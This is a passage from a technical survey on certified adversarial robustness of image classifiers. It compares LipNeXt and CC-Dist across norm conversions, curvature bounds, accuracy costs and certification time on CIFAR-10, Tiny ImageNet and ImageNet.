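In De Palma's comparison with earlier work, CC-Dist has the highest certified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The teacher accounts for a modest part of this lead. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. De Palma tuned the training settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

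### Converting between norms

The results for LipNeXt and CC-Dist use different norms, so we cannot compare their percentages directly. Lipschitz and curvature methods mostly use the 2-norm because orthogonal matrices preserve it and because spectral norms and eigenvalues measure Euclidean stretching and bending. Interval bounds fit the max norm because a max-norm ball is a box.

For a perturbation δ of an input with n features,

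‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_∞.

The left inequality becomes an equality if only one feature changes, and the right one does if all features change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072 and √n ≈ 55.4.

A Euclidean certificate of 36/255 therefore guarantees a max-norm radius of 36/(255 · 55.4), or about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Guaranteeing a max-norm radius of 8/255 would require a Euclidean certificate of 55.4 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about 12 times as large as 36/255.

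The conversion in the other direction is just as unfavorable. A max-norm certificate of 8/255 covers perturbations that change every value by 8/255, which have a Euclidean length of 1.74. But it guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255 ≈ 0.03, because it does not cover a perturbation that changes a single value by slightly more than 8/255.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that Lecuyer and colleagues used such inequalities to turn Euclidean guarantees from randomized smoothing into max-norm ones. The same conversion turns LipNeXt's largest Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10, 108/255, into a max-norm radius of 1.95/255, close to one of the radii De Palma used.

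| Network | Max-norm radius | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 1.95/255, converted | 81.5 | 45.9 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.6 | 64.6 |

CC-Dist certifies nearly 19 percentage points more images than LipNeXt at almost the same accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where the input dimension n is 12,288, the same Euclidean radius guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.97/255 in each input value. LipNeXt certifies 18.0% of images at that radius, while CC-Dist certifies 27.9% at 1/255.

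These comparisons put LipNeXt at a disadvantage because it was trained for Euclidean perturbations and may resist larger max-norm perturbations than the conversion can prove. Comparing Euclidean certificates puts CC-Dist at a similar disadvantage. Its max-norm certificates at 2/255 guarantee a Euclidean radius of only 2/255, while the smaller LipNeXt certifies 71.2% of images at a radius 18 times as large.

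### Why penalized networks stayed small

Networks trained with cross-Lipschitz or curvature penalties have been much smaller in the experiments described so far. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificates cover only networks with one hidden layer, and their CIFAR-10 network has about 3.2 million weights. CRT's MNIST networks have at most four layers and about 2.9 million weights.

Later versions improved but remain well behind LipNeXt at radius 36/255. Fazlyab and colleagues used pairwise slope bounds to certify 18.0% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 35.0% for LipNeXt. In Entesari and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best result with a curvature penalty was 52.1%, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt trained without generated images.

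The original cross-Lipschitz bound is hard to apply to deep networks because of the number of paths through them, and the curvature bound is hard to apply because it grows quickly with depth. Suppose every layer has a curvature constant of 1, and we apply the composition rule, K ≤ L_out · K_in + K_out · L_in², one layer at a time.

| Layers | Slope of each layer | Slope bound | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
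| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 21 | 3,900 |

With 32 layers, an excess slope of 10% per layer multiplies the slope bound by 21 and the curvature bound by about 120. A penalty strong enough to prevent this growth in a deep network also restricts what the network can learn.

Limiting every layer's slope to 1 slows the growth, but a curvature certificate can then improve little on the one from the slope bound L, because networks like LipNeXt are designed to keep the slope at the input close to L. Suppose the margin is 0.5, L is √2 and the slope at the input is 1.3. For the curvature certificate to give at least as large a radius as L does, K must be at most 0.65, by the condition K ≤ 2L(L − G)/g from the section on curvature certificates. This is far below the 32 in the table. LipNeXt has no finite K because the slope of the absolute value jumps at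 zero.

### The price in accuracy

A slope limit does not by itself make a classifier less accurate. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces its slope to at most 1 without changing its predictions. It is harder to obtain large margins at that slope. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with slope at most 1 can approximate any function with the same slope limit, but the proof covers only functions with a single output, and the question is open for classifiers with many scores.

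In practice, certifying larger radii usually lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, AOL certifies more images than LipNeXt at a radius of 108/255 but is only 71.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% and 85.0% for the two LipNeXt networks.

De Palma's CC-Dist networks were trained with relaxations and have the same architecture as their teachers. They were less accurate than the teachers by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 23 points at 8/255, 3.4 points on Tiny ImageNet and 12.1 points on ImageNet64, and they also withstood fewer attacks. The total loss of accuracy is larger than these differences, because adversarial training had already made the teachers somewhat less accurate in exchange for robustness.

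More training data can reduce the accuracy lost by training for certification. When trained with generated images, LipNeXt reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 81.7% of images at a radius of 36/255. This network was twice as large as the biggest one trained without those images, so not all of the improvement comes from the data.

### Certification time

A network with a known Lipschitz bound needs one forward pass to certify an image, however many classes it has. Curvature certificates need a separate computation for each rival class. Solving Singla and Feizi's dual problem takes up to 600 gradient steps per rival, so the total grows with the number of classes the proof has to rule out.

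| Certificate | Work per image, 10 classes | Work per image, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Known slope | 1 forward pass | 1 forward pass |
| Closed form from curvature | 9 gradients | 999 gradients |
| Curvature dual | Up to 5,400 gradient steps | Up to 599,400 gradient steps |
| Branch and bound, as De Palma used it | Up to 600 seconds | Up to 600 seconds |

Randomized smoothing also scales to ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues say it takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. They note that most studies therefore test it on at most 1,000 images.

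Branch and bound often finishes well before its time limit because quick bounds or an attack settle many images. De Palma's verification runs each used one graphics processor and took from under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days for the 50,000 images of ImageNet64, or about 21 seconds per ImageNet64 image. De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check individual inputs in real time.

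On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 6% of the images survived the attack on CC-Dist but were not certified, and a longer search might certify some of them. For LipNeXt, more computation at test time would not certify more images unless it produced a tighter slope bound.
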